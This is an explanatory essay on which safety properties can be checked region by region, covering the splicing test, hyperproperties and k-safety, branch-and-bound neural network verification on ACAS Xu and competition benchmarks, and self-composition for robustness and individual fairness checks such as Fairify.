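# Which safety properties can be checked region by region, and which cannot

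## What it means to check a property region by region

People who check large systems usually divide the possible inputs into regions, examine the system on each region separately, and then draw a conclusion about the whole. A program that verifies a neural network may divide the network's input space into many small boxes. An auditor may go through a bank's lending model one branch at a time, and a tester may put the same questions to a language model in one language after another. This saves work because each region is smaller than the whole and different people or machines can check different regions. For some properties, a pass in every region proves that the whole system passes, but for others it proves very little.

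Suppose a shop runs an automatic help line that tells customers how many days they have to return a purchase. Customers write in English or Spanish. The shop requires that the help line never answer "0 days" and that it give everyone the same answer. One tester checks the answers to English messages and finds that they are always 30 days. Another checks the answers to Spanish messages and finds that they are always 14 days. Each tester reports a pass on both requirements.

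The help line meets the requirement about "0 days", because a forbidden answer would have to turn up in one of the two languages, and it turned up in neither. But English and Spanish customers get different answers, so the help line breaks the requirement that answers be the same in both languages, even though neither tester made a mistake. Someone would have had to compare the two sets of results to notice the fault.

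### Systems, regions and local properties

Here, a *system* is a function f that assigns an output f(x) to every input x. If a system answers partly at random, f(x) is the probability distribution over its answers. A *property* is the set P of all systems that meet some requirement. Treating requirements as sets of systems makes it possible to prove things about all requirements at once.

A *region* is a subset of the inputs. A *partition* divides all the inputs into regions that do not overlap, while a *cover* is a set of regions that together contain every input and may overlap. Partitions are easier to reason about because any choice of behaviour on each region defines a single system. With a cover, the chosen behaviours must agree wherever two regions overlap.

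A *regional verdict* is the pass or fail result of checking the system on one region alone. The check depends only on how f behaves on that region, so it amounts to a list of acceptable behaviours there. A property is *local* over a partition if we can choose one check per region so that a system has the property exactly when every region passes. The checks may differ from region to region and need not resemble the original requirement.

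Suppose a tiny version of the help line handles two languages, with one formal and one informal message in each, and can answer 0, 14 or 30. There are then 3⁴ = 81 possible systems. "Never answer 0" allows 2⁴ = 16 of them. It allows four behaviours within each language, which combine into the same 4 × 4 = 16 systems, so checking each language separately enforces the property exactly. "Give everyone the same answer" allows only three systems. It allows three behaviours within each language, but these combine into nine systems, six of which give the two languages different answers.

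### The splicing test

Counting is infeasible for systems of realistic size, but we can test for locality without it. We take two systems that have the property and build a new one that copies one of them on some regions and the other on the rest. If any such combination lacks the property, the property is not local over that partition. If every combination has it and the partition has finitely many regions, the property is local.

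For one half of the proof, suppose the property is local and that f and g both have it. Then f and g pass the check in every region. Their splice matches either f or g throughout each region, so it also passes every check and therefore has the property.

For the other half, suppose that splicing two systems in P always yields a system in P. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the regions, and let Pᵢ be the set of behaviours on Rᵢ that occur in at least one system in P. A system passes the check for Rᵢ if its behaviour there belongs to Pᵢ. Every system in P passes all the checks by the definition of Pᵢ. We still have to show that any system h that passes them all belongs to P.

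- Because h passes on R₁, some system f₁ in P coincides with h on R₁. In the same way there are systems f₂, …, fₙ in P that coincide with h on R₂, …, Rₙ.
- Start with f₁ and replace its behaviour on R₂ with that of f₂. The result is a splice of two systems in P, so it is in P, and it agrees with h on both R₁ and R₂.
- Do the same for R₃, and so on. After n − 1 replacements the result agrees with h everywhere. It is h, so h is in P.

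In symbols, P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ: the allowed set is a product of regional sets.

The same condition appears independently in other fields. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) call the two-component version "mix and match". The set {(00,00), (11,11)} is not a product because mixing its members gives (00,11) and (11,00), which it lacks. Adding those two pairs makes it a product. *Propositional Team Logics* (Yang and Väänänen, 2016) uses the condition to define when two groups of columns in a data table are independent. For any two rows, there must be a row that matches one of them on the first group of columns and the other on the second group. In its example, a table of gas valves and a warning lamp, the lamp is independent of a valve if every combination of valve position and lamp state occurs, but not if the valve is never closed while the lamp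 is on. In the case of regions, each row is an allowed system and each column is an input.

The requirement that the help line never answer 0 passes the splicing test, because if neither of two systems ever answers 0, no splice of them does. The sameness requirement fails the test. A system that always answers 30 and a system that always answers 14 are each consistent across languages, but they can be spliced into the help line that the two testers passed, which answers 30 in one language and 14 in another. This one counterexample is enough to show that no set of pass-or-fail checks can settle sameness language by language, because the short half of the proof holds whatever the regional checks look like.

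We can even say how much information the verdicts leave out. Suppose each tester holds one answer, written as a string of n bits, and the two want to know for certain whether their answers are equal. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* proves, mainly by splicing, that they must exchange at least n bits. An exchange of c bits can produce at most 2ᶜ different sequences, and the pairs of answers that produce any one sequence form a product. If the pairs (x,x) and (y,y) produced the same sequence for two different answers x and y, then (x,y) would produce it too, and the testers would wrongly declare x and y equal. So each of the 2ⁿ equal pairs needs its own sequence, and c must be at least n. A one-bit verdict from each tester falls far short of that. But if the testers share random bits and accept some fixed chance of error, a constant number of bits is enough, however long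 the answers are.

### Which properties are local over every partition

"Never answer 0" is a *single-input property*, a requirement of the form "for every input x, the output f(x) is acceptable for x". Which outputs are acceptable may vary with x. Single-input properties pass the splicing test however we draw the regions, because each output of a splice comes from a system whose output at that input was acceptable.

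With finitely many inputs, only single-input properties are local over every partition. One such partition puts each input in its own region. If a property is local over that partition, its regional checks amount to a separate list of acceptable outputs for each input, which makes it a single-input property.

Other properties can still be local over some partitions. Every property is local over the partition with a single region, since checking that region means checking the whole system. The weaker requirement that the help line give one answer within each language is local over the partition into English and Spanish. It is not local over the partition into formal and informal messages, because a splice could pair a formal English answer of 30 with an informal English answer of 14. Splitting regions can destroy locality, but merging them cannot, because every splice over the merged regions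 was already a splice over the original ones.

When there are infinitely many inputs, a property can be local over every finite partition without being a single-input property. Let the inputs be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and require that the output be *bounded*, meaning that there is some number that no output exceeds. If two systems are bounded, the larger of their two limits bounds any splice of them, so the property is local over every finite partition. But it is not a single-input property, because any output is acceptable at any one input. The system f(x) = x passes at each input taken alone, yet its outputs grow without limit. The proof above fails here because replacing regions one at a time never reaches the end of an infinite list.

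Krebs, Meier and colleagues give a version about running time in *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties* (2017). Suppose a system has, for every number n, a run that stops only after n steps. Each run could have come from a system that always stops within some fixed time, but this system has no such limit. In practice, this is easy to fix by naming the limit in advance. "Every run stops within 1,000 steps" can be checked on each run alone.

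### Upward and downward

When a property is not local, regional results may still be useful because they can still be conclusive in one direction. Suppose the regional check applies the original requirement to each region as if it were the whole. A property then works *upward* if passing in every region implies passing overall, and *downward* if passing overall implies passing in every region.

| Requirement | Upward | Downward |
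|---|---|---|
| Single-input property ("never answer 0") | yes | yes |
| All pairs of inputs get the same answer | no | yes |
| Average error is at most 5% | yes | no |
| Exact demographic parity (two groups receive the positive decision at the same rate) | no | no |

If a property works upward, a checker can prove that the whole system passes by checking each region. A single bad region is enough to show that the system fails if the property works downward. For example, if two Spanish messages get different answers, the checker doesn't need to look at the English ones.

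If the average error is at most 5% in every region, it is also at most 5% overall, because the overall average is a weighted mean of the regional averages. The converse is false. With two regions of equal size, a system that errs on 0% of one and 10% of the other meets the limit overall but fails in one region. Splicing shows that no other regional threshold can match the overall limit. Take a second system with the two error rates swapped, which also meets the limit overall. Any regional thresholds that pass both systems would also pass the combination of their bad halves, which errs on 10% of all inputs. The overall limit can instead be checked by recording the number of errors and the number of inputs in each region. Such a *regional summary* replaces the regional verdict with figures that can be added up. For exact parity, holding in every region does not imply holding overall, nor the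 reverse, because the two groups may be spread unevenly over the regions.

Logicians who study properties of sets use similar terms. Yang and Väänänen call a property "downward closed" if it passes from a set to all its subsets, and "union closed" if it passes from sets to their union, which is what "upward" means here. "Upward closed", in *Possible and impossible conditionals for team logics* (2026), is a different and stronger condition. The counterpart of a single-input property is a *flat* property, which holds of a set exactly when it holds of each member on its own. Krebs and colleagues say that flatness is equivalent to downward and union closure together. For infinite sets, this is true only if union closure covers unions of infinitely many sets, as it does in Yang and Väänänen's definition. Bounded running time, an example from Krebs and colleagues, is preserved when taking subsets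 or the union of two sets, but it is not flat.

### Trace properties, hyperproperties and k-safety

Most software passes through a sequence of states as it runs, and many safety requirements concern what happens during the run. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) provides the standard framework for such requirements. It defines a *trace* as the sequence of states in one run and models a system as the set of all traces it can produce.

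A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces. A system satisfies it if every one of the system's traces is in the set, so one can check each trace by itself. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, each representing an acceptable system, and a system satisfies it if its whole set of traces is a member. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all sets of acceptable traces. Some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, and the wider notion exists mainly to express security requirements. For instance, whether a program leaks a secret usually depends on how its traces compare with one another.

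When a neural network is deterministic, its input determines the entire run, as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out, so each run corresponds to one input and its output. Requiring the network's confidence in every classification to exceed some threshold therefore concerns one run at a time, whereas global robustness is a hyperproperty because it compares the network's outputs on similar inputs.

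A small change in wording can determine whether a requirement is a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider compare two clauses that might appear in a service contract. One requires the mean response time to be below one second in each run, and the other requires this only of the mean over all runs. Only the per-run clause is a trace property. Suppose a system has a hundred runs with one request each, and 99 of the responses take half a second while the last takes 20 seconds. The mean over all runs is about 0.7 seconds, so the system satisfies the overall clause, but the slow run violates the per-run clause. You can't tell from the slow run alone whether the overall mean is acceptable, because that depends on how many quick responses in other runs offset it.

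Many hyperproperties, unlike an average over all runs, can be refuted with just a few runs. A *k-safety property* is one whose violation can always be shown with at most k finite runs, and neither extending those runs nor adding others can undo the violation. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) gives an example with k = 2, which can be illustrated with a lamp. If the lamp is on at some step of one run, it must be on at the same step of every other run. Two runs of two steps each refute this if the lamp stays on in one and goes off at the second step in the other. Robustness and individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment, also have k = 2. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) defines a related class by the number of runs one must consider at a time, and trace properties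 are the case where that number is one.

Larger values of k occur too. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret by splitting it into k shares, and require that its runs never together reveal all k shares. If k = 3 and each run outputs one share, three runs together can reveal the secret, but no single run or pair of runs can, so checking pairs would miss the violation. They also prove that any k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side.

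A requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below one second is not a k-safety property for any k. No finite set of slow runs can prove a violation, because the system might have another run with enough quick responses to bring the mean below one second. A limit on the longest response in each run is a trace property, so someone who needs a guarantee and can check only single runs might prefer this cruder limit, even though it rejects some systems whose mean is acceptable.

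If a system satisfies a k-safety property, so does every subset of its runs, because a set of runs that contains no violation has no subset that contains one. This is not true of all hyperproperties, as a counterexample from Clarkson and Schneider shows. Their system nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that the possible outputs be independent of the secret. The subset of runs in which it outputs the secret bit violates that requirement, because the output always equals the secret.

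Requirements for AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and takes actions, contain the same mixture. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) tabulates example specifications, and a single run is enough to check most of them. For example, an agent must authenticate a customer before it retrieves the customer's order, and it must not use a permission after it has been revoked. One entry requires that the agent's output not depend on the content of a source marked as potential junk. Testing that requires knowing what the agent would have output if the source had contained something else, so Barke and Murali class it as a hyperproperty. They did not find this entry stated explicitly in the work they surveyed, but they regard it as a natural extension of specifications already in use.

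### Local over which partition of which space?

Whether a property is local depends on what is being divided. Clarkson and Schneider's simplest example of a trace property is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This rule is local over runs, because a system obeys it exactly when each of its runs does, but it is not local over the steps within a run. Suppose one run reads a file early on and then does nothing, while another does nothing at first and writes to the network later. Both obey the rule, but joining the early steps of the first to the late steps of the second produces a run that breaks it. To enforce the rule, a monitor that checked each step without remembering earlier ones would have to forbid either all file reads or all network writes.

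Whether a run satisfies a property can also depend on what is recorded. Barke and Murali consider the rule that no agent may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. They apply it to an agent that acquires a resource and then has a sub-agent work on it. One log of this run may show the parent releasing the resource before the sub-agent starts, while another may show the release only after the sub-agent has finished. The first log satisfies the rule and the second violates it, although the agents did the same things in both. Anyone who says that this rule can be checked run by run is therefore assuming a particular way of recording runs.

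## Properties of single inputs: split the domain and check every part

A single-input property is local over every partition, so a verifier can choose the regions freely. Programs that verify neural networks rely on this when they start with all the inputs in one region and split any region they cannot decide. They never have to compare the pieces afterwards.

A verifier starts from a network, a bounded set of inputs and a requirement on the output. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reduces many kinds of requirement to checking whether one number stays positive. Suppose an image classifier must score "cat" above "dog" on certain inputs. We add a final layer that subtracts the dog score from the cat score, then look for the smallest difference over those inputs. The requirement holds if this minimum is positive. If it is negative,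 the input that produces it is a counterexample. Finding the exact minimum can take very long, but a verifier rarely needs it, because proving that the difference never falls below, say, 0.1 is enough to show that the requirement holds.

### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers use *branch and bound*, which works on one region at a time:

1. Compute a limit that the output provably cannot pass anywhere in the region. If that limit is good enough for the property, accept the region.
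2. Otherwise, run the network on some inputs from the region. If one of them violates the property, stop, because the whole network fails.
3. Otherwise, split the region and repeat these steps on each part.

Once no region remains, the proof is complete. This works because single-input properties hold both upward and downward.

Many networks are built from the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As an example small enough to work by hand, let f(x) = ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to check that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. We can bound f with *interval arithmetic*, which finds the range of each part of a formula separately and then combines the ranges.

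| Region | Range of ReLU(x) | Range of −x | Upper bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | undecided |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | proved |
| [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 | proved |

On the whole domain the bound is 2, which proves nothing. There is no counterexample to find either, because the true maximum is 1, at x = −1. The bound is too high because ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and −x reaches 1 only at x = −1, while interval arithmetic adds the two as if they could happen together. After a split at 0, both halves have the bound 1, and the property is proved. (The halves share the point 0, so strictly they form a cover, but checking a point twice does no harm.)

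If we had split at 0.8, the left part would still have had the bound 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and needed another split. In this example the bound never exceeds the true maximum by more than the width of the region, so regions of width 0.5 are always small enough. If the limit had been 0.8 instead of 1.5, no splitting could have helped, and the procedure would have stopped as soon as it tried x = −1.

The splits form a tree with the whole domain at the root. Ren, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) that every path down the tree must end in a proved region. They report tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 on five image classifiers. They also found that the bound nearly always improves from one split to the next, so their program skips ahead along a path instead of computing a bound at every step. This cut average verification time by 17 to 30 percent.

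There is a trade-off between the number of regions and the computation spent on each. Interval arithmetic is fast but gives loose bounds. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses bounds that are slower to compute but account for several neurons at once, so it needs far fewer splits.

Because the regions are independent, different machines can check them at the same time. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) explains why it then also matters how evenly the split divides the work. If one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds and another produces parts that take 150 and 160, the total work is the same, but two machines finish the first split in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

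A verifier can also reuse work on a large region when it checks the region's parts. If no input in a region can switch on a certain combination of neurons, the same is true of any smaller region inside it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that storing and reusing these impossible combinations made verification up to 1.9 times as fast across three kinds of task, including input splitting.

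### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One version consists of 45 small neural networks with 300 neurons each. Every network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. That network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

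Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Under one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer. Under another, as described by MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, the network must repeat a "clear of conflict" advisory if the two aircraft have no vertical separation and are more than 12,000 feet apart. Each property gives ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores, so a single situation is enough to show a violation.

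Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 in that year's round of the annual competition, where the limit was 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. One of the three, nnenum, needed less than two seconds for several of the checks. ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks in 2026, but it now does little to separate the best tools.

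The 139 proofs cover only these networks and only single advisories. Engineers trained the networks to imitate large lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) checks properties from the same literature on the tables themselves and finds genuine violations. A proof about the networks therefore does not apply to an aircraft that uses the tables, even though the two give similar advice. Proofs about single advisories also do not establish whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

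### Why cutting up the inputs fails for images

ACAS Xu has only five inputs. If we divide each input's range into 10 parts, d inputs give 10ᵈ regions, so ACAS Xu has 100,000. A program that checked a million regions per second would finish in a tenth of a second. With 10 inputs it would need almost three hours, and with 20 inputs about three million years. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which give about 10⁹²⁵ regions even if we only halve each range.

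Branch and bound does not have to cut every range, so these figures are not a lower limit. Sometimes a few cuts are enough, however many inputs there are. But if we cut only inputs, the growth is sometimes unavoidable, and we can show this by extending a small network from Bunel and colleagues.

The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the second ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The output is minus their sum, and the task is to prove that it always stays above −5. Its true minimum is −4.

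- Interval arithmetic on the whole domain lets each neuron reach 4, so it gives the bound −8.
- If we halve the range of one input, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 4 in one half and between −4 and 2 in the other. The bound improves to −6, which is still too low.
- If we halve both ranges, all four regions have the bound −4, and the proof is complete.

We could also split on the state of a neuron, which takes two cases instead of four. A ReLU neuron is *active* if its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Where the first neuron is active, x₁ + x₂ is positive, so the second neuron outputs 0 and the network's output is at least −4. Where the first neuron is inactive, it outputs 0, and the network's output is again at least −4.

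The difference grows quickly with more inputs. Suppose the first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d), the second computes ReLU(−x₁ − … − x_d), and we want to prove that the output stays above −(2d + 1). The interval bound starts at −4d and is no better than −4d + 2c after c halvings. No region can be verified before d halvings, so the proof takes at least 2ᵈ regions. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million regions, while splitting on the first neuron still takes only two.

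Splitting on neurons also divides up the inputs. The inputs that make the first neuron active form a region whose border runs diagonally across the domain instead of parallel to an axis. A single-input property can be checked over regions of any shape, so this split works for it, though it would not work for a property that could be checked only over boxes.

In an image network, a neuron typically adds up contributions from many pixels, so halving the range of one pixel hardly narrows the neuron's range. Wu and colleagues found that input splitting works reasonably well on ACAS Xu but scales badly to image networks. Ferrari and colleagues call it inefficient for inputs with many dimensions and split only neurons. Some tools use both methods. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 neural network verification competition, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on large ones (Ladner, Kaulen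 and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Splitting on neurons can also produce too many cases to check one by one. A network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive states (Swisa and Katz, 2025, *Learning to Split*), or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers can avoid checking every combination because fixing one neuron's state often determines the states of others, as in the example above. How often this happens depends on which neuron they pick. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the next neuron on ACAS Xu networks, and it reduced the average verification time by 6 to 56 percent compared with older selection rules.

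Verifiers also prove much narrower properties of image networks than of ACAS Xu. A typical check fixes one picture and its label, and requires the network to give the same label to every picture whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount. Robustness in general compares two inputs, but fixing the picture and label in advance makes it a single-input property on a small box. Even so, the best tool does not always finish. In 2025 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 such checks on one set of image networks within 100 seconds each. On two small vision transformers, with two and three layers, it settled 125 of 200. These benchmarks exclude many of the easy cases, so the tool would settle a larger share of checks on pictures chosen at random.

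The difficulty of a check depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. The same tool settled all 18 checks on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 inputs. But some of those checks let only a single pixel vary, so their regions were small.

### Gaps, samples and faulty verifiers

Wu and colleagues state that splitting gives a correct answer provided that the parts together contain every input and the method used on each part is reliable. If a verifier divides a domain into 100,000 regions, proves the property on 99,999 of them and runs out of time on the last, it has not proved the property for the whole domain, because a network that is unsafe only in the last region would pass the same 99,999 checks.

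Such a network also can't be called 99.999% safe, because the regions may differ in size and real inputs may fall into the unproved one far more often than its size suggests. The property still holds on every region that passed, so an operator could use the network only there and switch to a simpler system elsewhere.

People sometimes test a sample of inputs from a region instead of proving the property for the whole region. Sampling works well for finding counterexamples, but it cannot establish that there are none. A proof needs an upper bound on the true maximum output, and the largest output in a sample is only a lower bound. If bad inputs make up one billionth of a region, a million random samples will miss all of them about 99.9% of the time.

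SobolBox, a tool in the competition, spreads sample points over the region and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it declares the property safe without having checked every part of the region. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu in 2025 it did fairly well, with only one result the organisers counted as wrong. On a benchmark of 1,080 checks with 30 inputs each, α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found counterexamples for the other 647. SobolBox declared 795 safe, so at least 362 of those verdicts were wrong.

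Even verifiers that compute proper bounds can have bugs. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists entirely of checks with hidden counterexamples, so every "safe" verdict on it is an error. CORA gave 18 such verdicts and NeuralSAT 12. Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed these errors, because nobody knows the right answer when all tools fail to find a counterexample. In 2026 second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Its rank is good evidence that people can now build a competitive verifier quickly, but users of any such tool still need a reason to trust its "safe" verdicts. As a longer-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

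Rounding adds a smaller gap, because many verifiers model arithmetic on exact real numbers, while computers round. The organisers in 2025 found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For an input very close to the limit, the verdict may depend on the hardware.

### "Never output X" for a language model

Suppose a company requires that its language model never output a certain string X, such as a password. Like the help line's rule against answering "0 days", this requirement is a single-input property, so it is local over any partition of the prompts, whether by language, subject or length. If the model answers partly at random, the company can require that, for each prompt, the probability of X be zero or below some limit.

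The hard part is establishing the verdict for even one region. Language models read text as *tokens*, words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Dividing them by language or subject leaves regions still far too large to list. Branch and bound avoids listing inputs, but only if it can compute a useful bound over a whole region, and it already has trouble with vision transformers that have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

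The competition benchmark closest to a language model is safeNLP, the one with 1,080 checks on which SobolBox did badly. It starts with sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and adds generated variants with the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the region is the smallest box containing those lists. A verifier then checks whether a small classifier, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proofs are therefore about the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample inside the box may also be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

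In practice, people test language models on samples of prompts from each region, which can disprove the property but cannot prove it for even one region.

Because each answer can be judged on its own, the company can also check every answer before the user sees it, instead of proving something about the model in advance. If X is a fixed string, a few lines of code can hold back any answer that contains it, and the guarantee then depends on that code rather than on the model. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using small verified classifiers similarly, as filters in front of larger language systems. But if X is a kind of content, such as dangerous medical advice, the filter has to recognise it in any wording. The filter will probably be a learned model itself, and proving that it never misses a case again means covering all possible texts.

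## Properties of pairs of inputs: robustness and individual fairness

The robustness checks on image networks start from one picture whose label is known, so misclassifying a single altered version of it is a violation. Many requirements have no such reference input. If a bank must treat two applicants alike whenever they differ only in sex, no single decision can show a violation, because either applicant may be given or refused a loan as long as both get the same answer.

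Requirements like this have the form "whenever x and x′ are related, f(x) and f(x′) agree". The relation determines which inputs to compare:

- For *individual fairness* in its simplest form, two people are related if they are identical except in protected attributes such as race or sex.
- For *global robustness*, two inputs are related if the distance between them is at most some small number ε.
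- For the help line that must give everyone the same answer, every two messages are related. A weaker requirement could relate only different wordings of the same question.

"Agree" usually means "are equal", but it can be any condition on the two outputs. For example, a bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if all else stays the same.

### Running two copies side by side

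The standard way to check such a property is *self-composition*, which runs two copies of the system side by side. Clarkson and Schneider's result on k-safety justifies this method. We give x to one copy and x′ to the other, and treat the pair (x, x′) as a single input to a larger system whose output is (f(x), f(x′)). For every related pair, f(x) and f(x′) must agree. This is a single-input property of the larger system, so we can divide the set of pairs however we like and check each part separately.

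For programs that run step by step, we also have to decide when each copy takes a step. Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019), in *Property Directed Self Composition*, search for this order together with the proof, because a good order can make the proof much simpler. For example, if both copies run a long loop together, one iteration at a time, it may be enough to show that their variables are equal after each iteration. But if one copy finishes the loop before the other starts, the proof has to describe everything the loop computes.

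*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to check these properties of neural networks with existing verifiers. The method places a small hand-built network in front of copies of the network being checked, to generate related inputs, and another behind them, to compute a number that is negative exactly when the outputs violate the requirement. For global robustness, the front network takes an input x and a shift of at most ε in each coordinate, and passes on both x and the shifted input. For individual fairness, it takes one person and produces a version of that person for each value of the protected attribute. Together, these parts form a single neural network whose one output must not fall below zero, a kind of problem that branch and bound can solve.

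Boetius and Leue ran no experiments. But in *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) merged two copies of a network into one and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the result. The verifier found violations of individual fairness within seconds.

The drawback is that there are many more combinations to check. With 100 regions, a single-input property takes 100 checks. A property of pairs requires checking each region against itself and every other region, which makes 100 + (100 × 99)/2 = 5,050 unordered pairs. A property that compares three inputs requires checking 171,700 unordered triples. Cutting each input of ACAS Xu into 10 parts gives 100,000 regions, which form about five billion pairs. A program that checked a million per second would need about 83 minutes, instead of a tenth of a second for single regions. Each check is also harder because it involves two copies of the network, with twice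 as many neurons.

### When regional verdicts are enough

We can skip a pair of regions if no input in one is related to any input in the other. If every related pair lies inside at least one region, we can skip all comparisons between different regions. The whole system then has the property exactly when each region passes the check on its own pairs.

To prove this, suppose every region passes, and take any related pair x and x′. Some region contains both, and since that region passed, f(x) and f(x′) agree. The pair was arbitrary, so the whole system has the property. Conversely, if the whole system has the property, the outputs agree for every related pair, including those inside any one region, so every region passes.

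With 100 regions, this brings the number of checks back from 5,050 to 100, although each check must still compare inputs within its region.

If a partition separates even one related pair x and x′, regional verdicts are no longer enough, for the same reason as with the help line. A system that answers "yes" throughout the region of x and "no" everywhere else passes in every region. (With a cover, a separated pair may still be safe, because both inputs may have to agree with a third one that lies in an overlap.)

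We can therefore divide inputs into regions by attributes that a related pair must share, but not by attributes in which the pair may differ. To check whether a lending model treats men and women alike, for example, we can divide applicants into age bands, because two people who differ only in sex fall into the same band. If we divide them by sex instead, no region contains a pair to compare, so a model that accepted every man and rejected every woman would pass the check.

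For inputs "within ε" of each other, we cannot safely cut any attribute, because the two inputs may differ slightly in all of them. If we cut the interval from 0 to 10 at 5, two inputs on either side of the cut, such as 4.99 and 5.01, end up in different regions however close they are. We can solve this by letting the regions overlap by ε, so that one runs from 0 to 5 + ε and the other from 5 to 10. If the smaller input of a related pair is below 5, the larger one is below 5 + ε, so both are in the left region. Otherwise both are in the right region.

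The same method works for boxes in any number of dimensions if we extend each box by ε along every axis, but the extra volume can be large. If the sides of the boxes are 10ε long, the extension adds about 60% to their volume in five dimensions. In 100 dimensions, it multiplies the volume by almost 14,000.

Security researchers used the condition before neural network researchers did. In *Decomposition instead of self-composition for proving the absence of timing channels* (2017), Antonopoulos, Gazzillo and colleagues wanted to prove that nobody can learn a program's secret by measuring how long it runs. This requires two runs with the same public input to take about the same time. They split the runs only at branches that don't depend on the secret, so any two runs with the same public input share a region.

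They could then replace the comparison inside each region with a check on single runs. Suppose a login program stops after 10 steps if the username is unknown, and otherwise takes 1,000 steps whatever the password is. We split the runs by whether the username is known, which is public. Every run takes 10 steps in one region and 1,000 in the other. Together, these two trace properties imply the property of pairs, that any two runs with the same public input take the same number of steps.

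### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, use regions to check the individual fairness of neural networks. They call a network M individually fair if there is no pair of people x and x′ in its input domain such that

1. x and x′ are equal in every attribute that is not protected,
2. they differ in at least one protected attribute, and
3. M(x) ≠ M(x′).

Their program, Fairify, gives two copies of the network to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, which searches for a pair of inputs that meets all three conditions. The network is unfair if Z3 finds such a pair and fair if Z3 proves that none exists. Z3 may also run out of time before doing either.

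Fairify first partitions the inputs to make the problem smaller. The user sets a maximum width for each attribute's range, and Fairify cuts any wider range into pieces of that width. Each region combines one piece, or one uncut range, from every attribute. Two people who meet the first condition have the same value for every unprotected attribute, so cuts along those attributes never put them in different regions.

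Biswas and Rajan also define a relaxed version in which some of the other attributes may differ slightly. Two people might count as similar if their ages are up to five years apart. Fairify doesn't split the range of such an attribute, because a split at age 40 would put a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old in different regions, and Fairify would never compare them.

The published algorithm makes no such exception for protected attributes, although cutting one would cause the same problem. This did no harm in the experiments, because the protected attributes had too few values to be cut, so every region contained all their values. The maximum width was 100 for the bank marketing and German credit data and 10 for the US census data, which gave 510, 201 and 16,000 regions respectively. In the census data, race has five values and sex has two. In the bank data, the protected attribute was age, which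 Kim and colleagues note had been reduced to two values.

The census data record age in years, and Fairify divides the ages into bands such as 80 to 89. This is fine when race is the protected attribute. But if age were protected under the same settings, Fairify would never compare a 35-year-old with a 65-year-old, so a network that discriminated between them could pass in every region.

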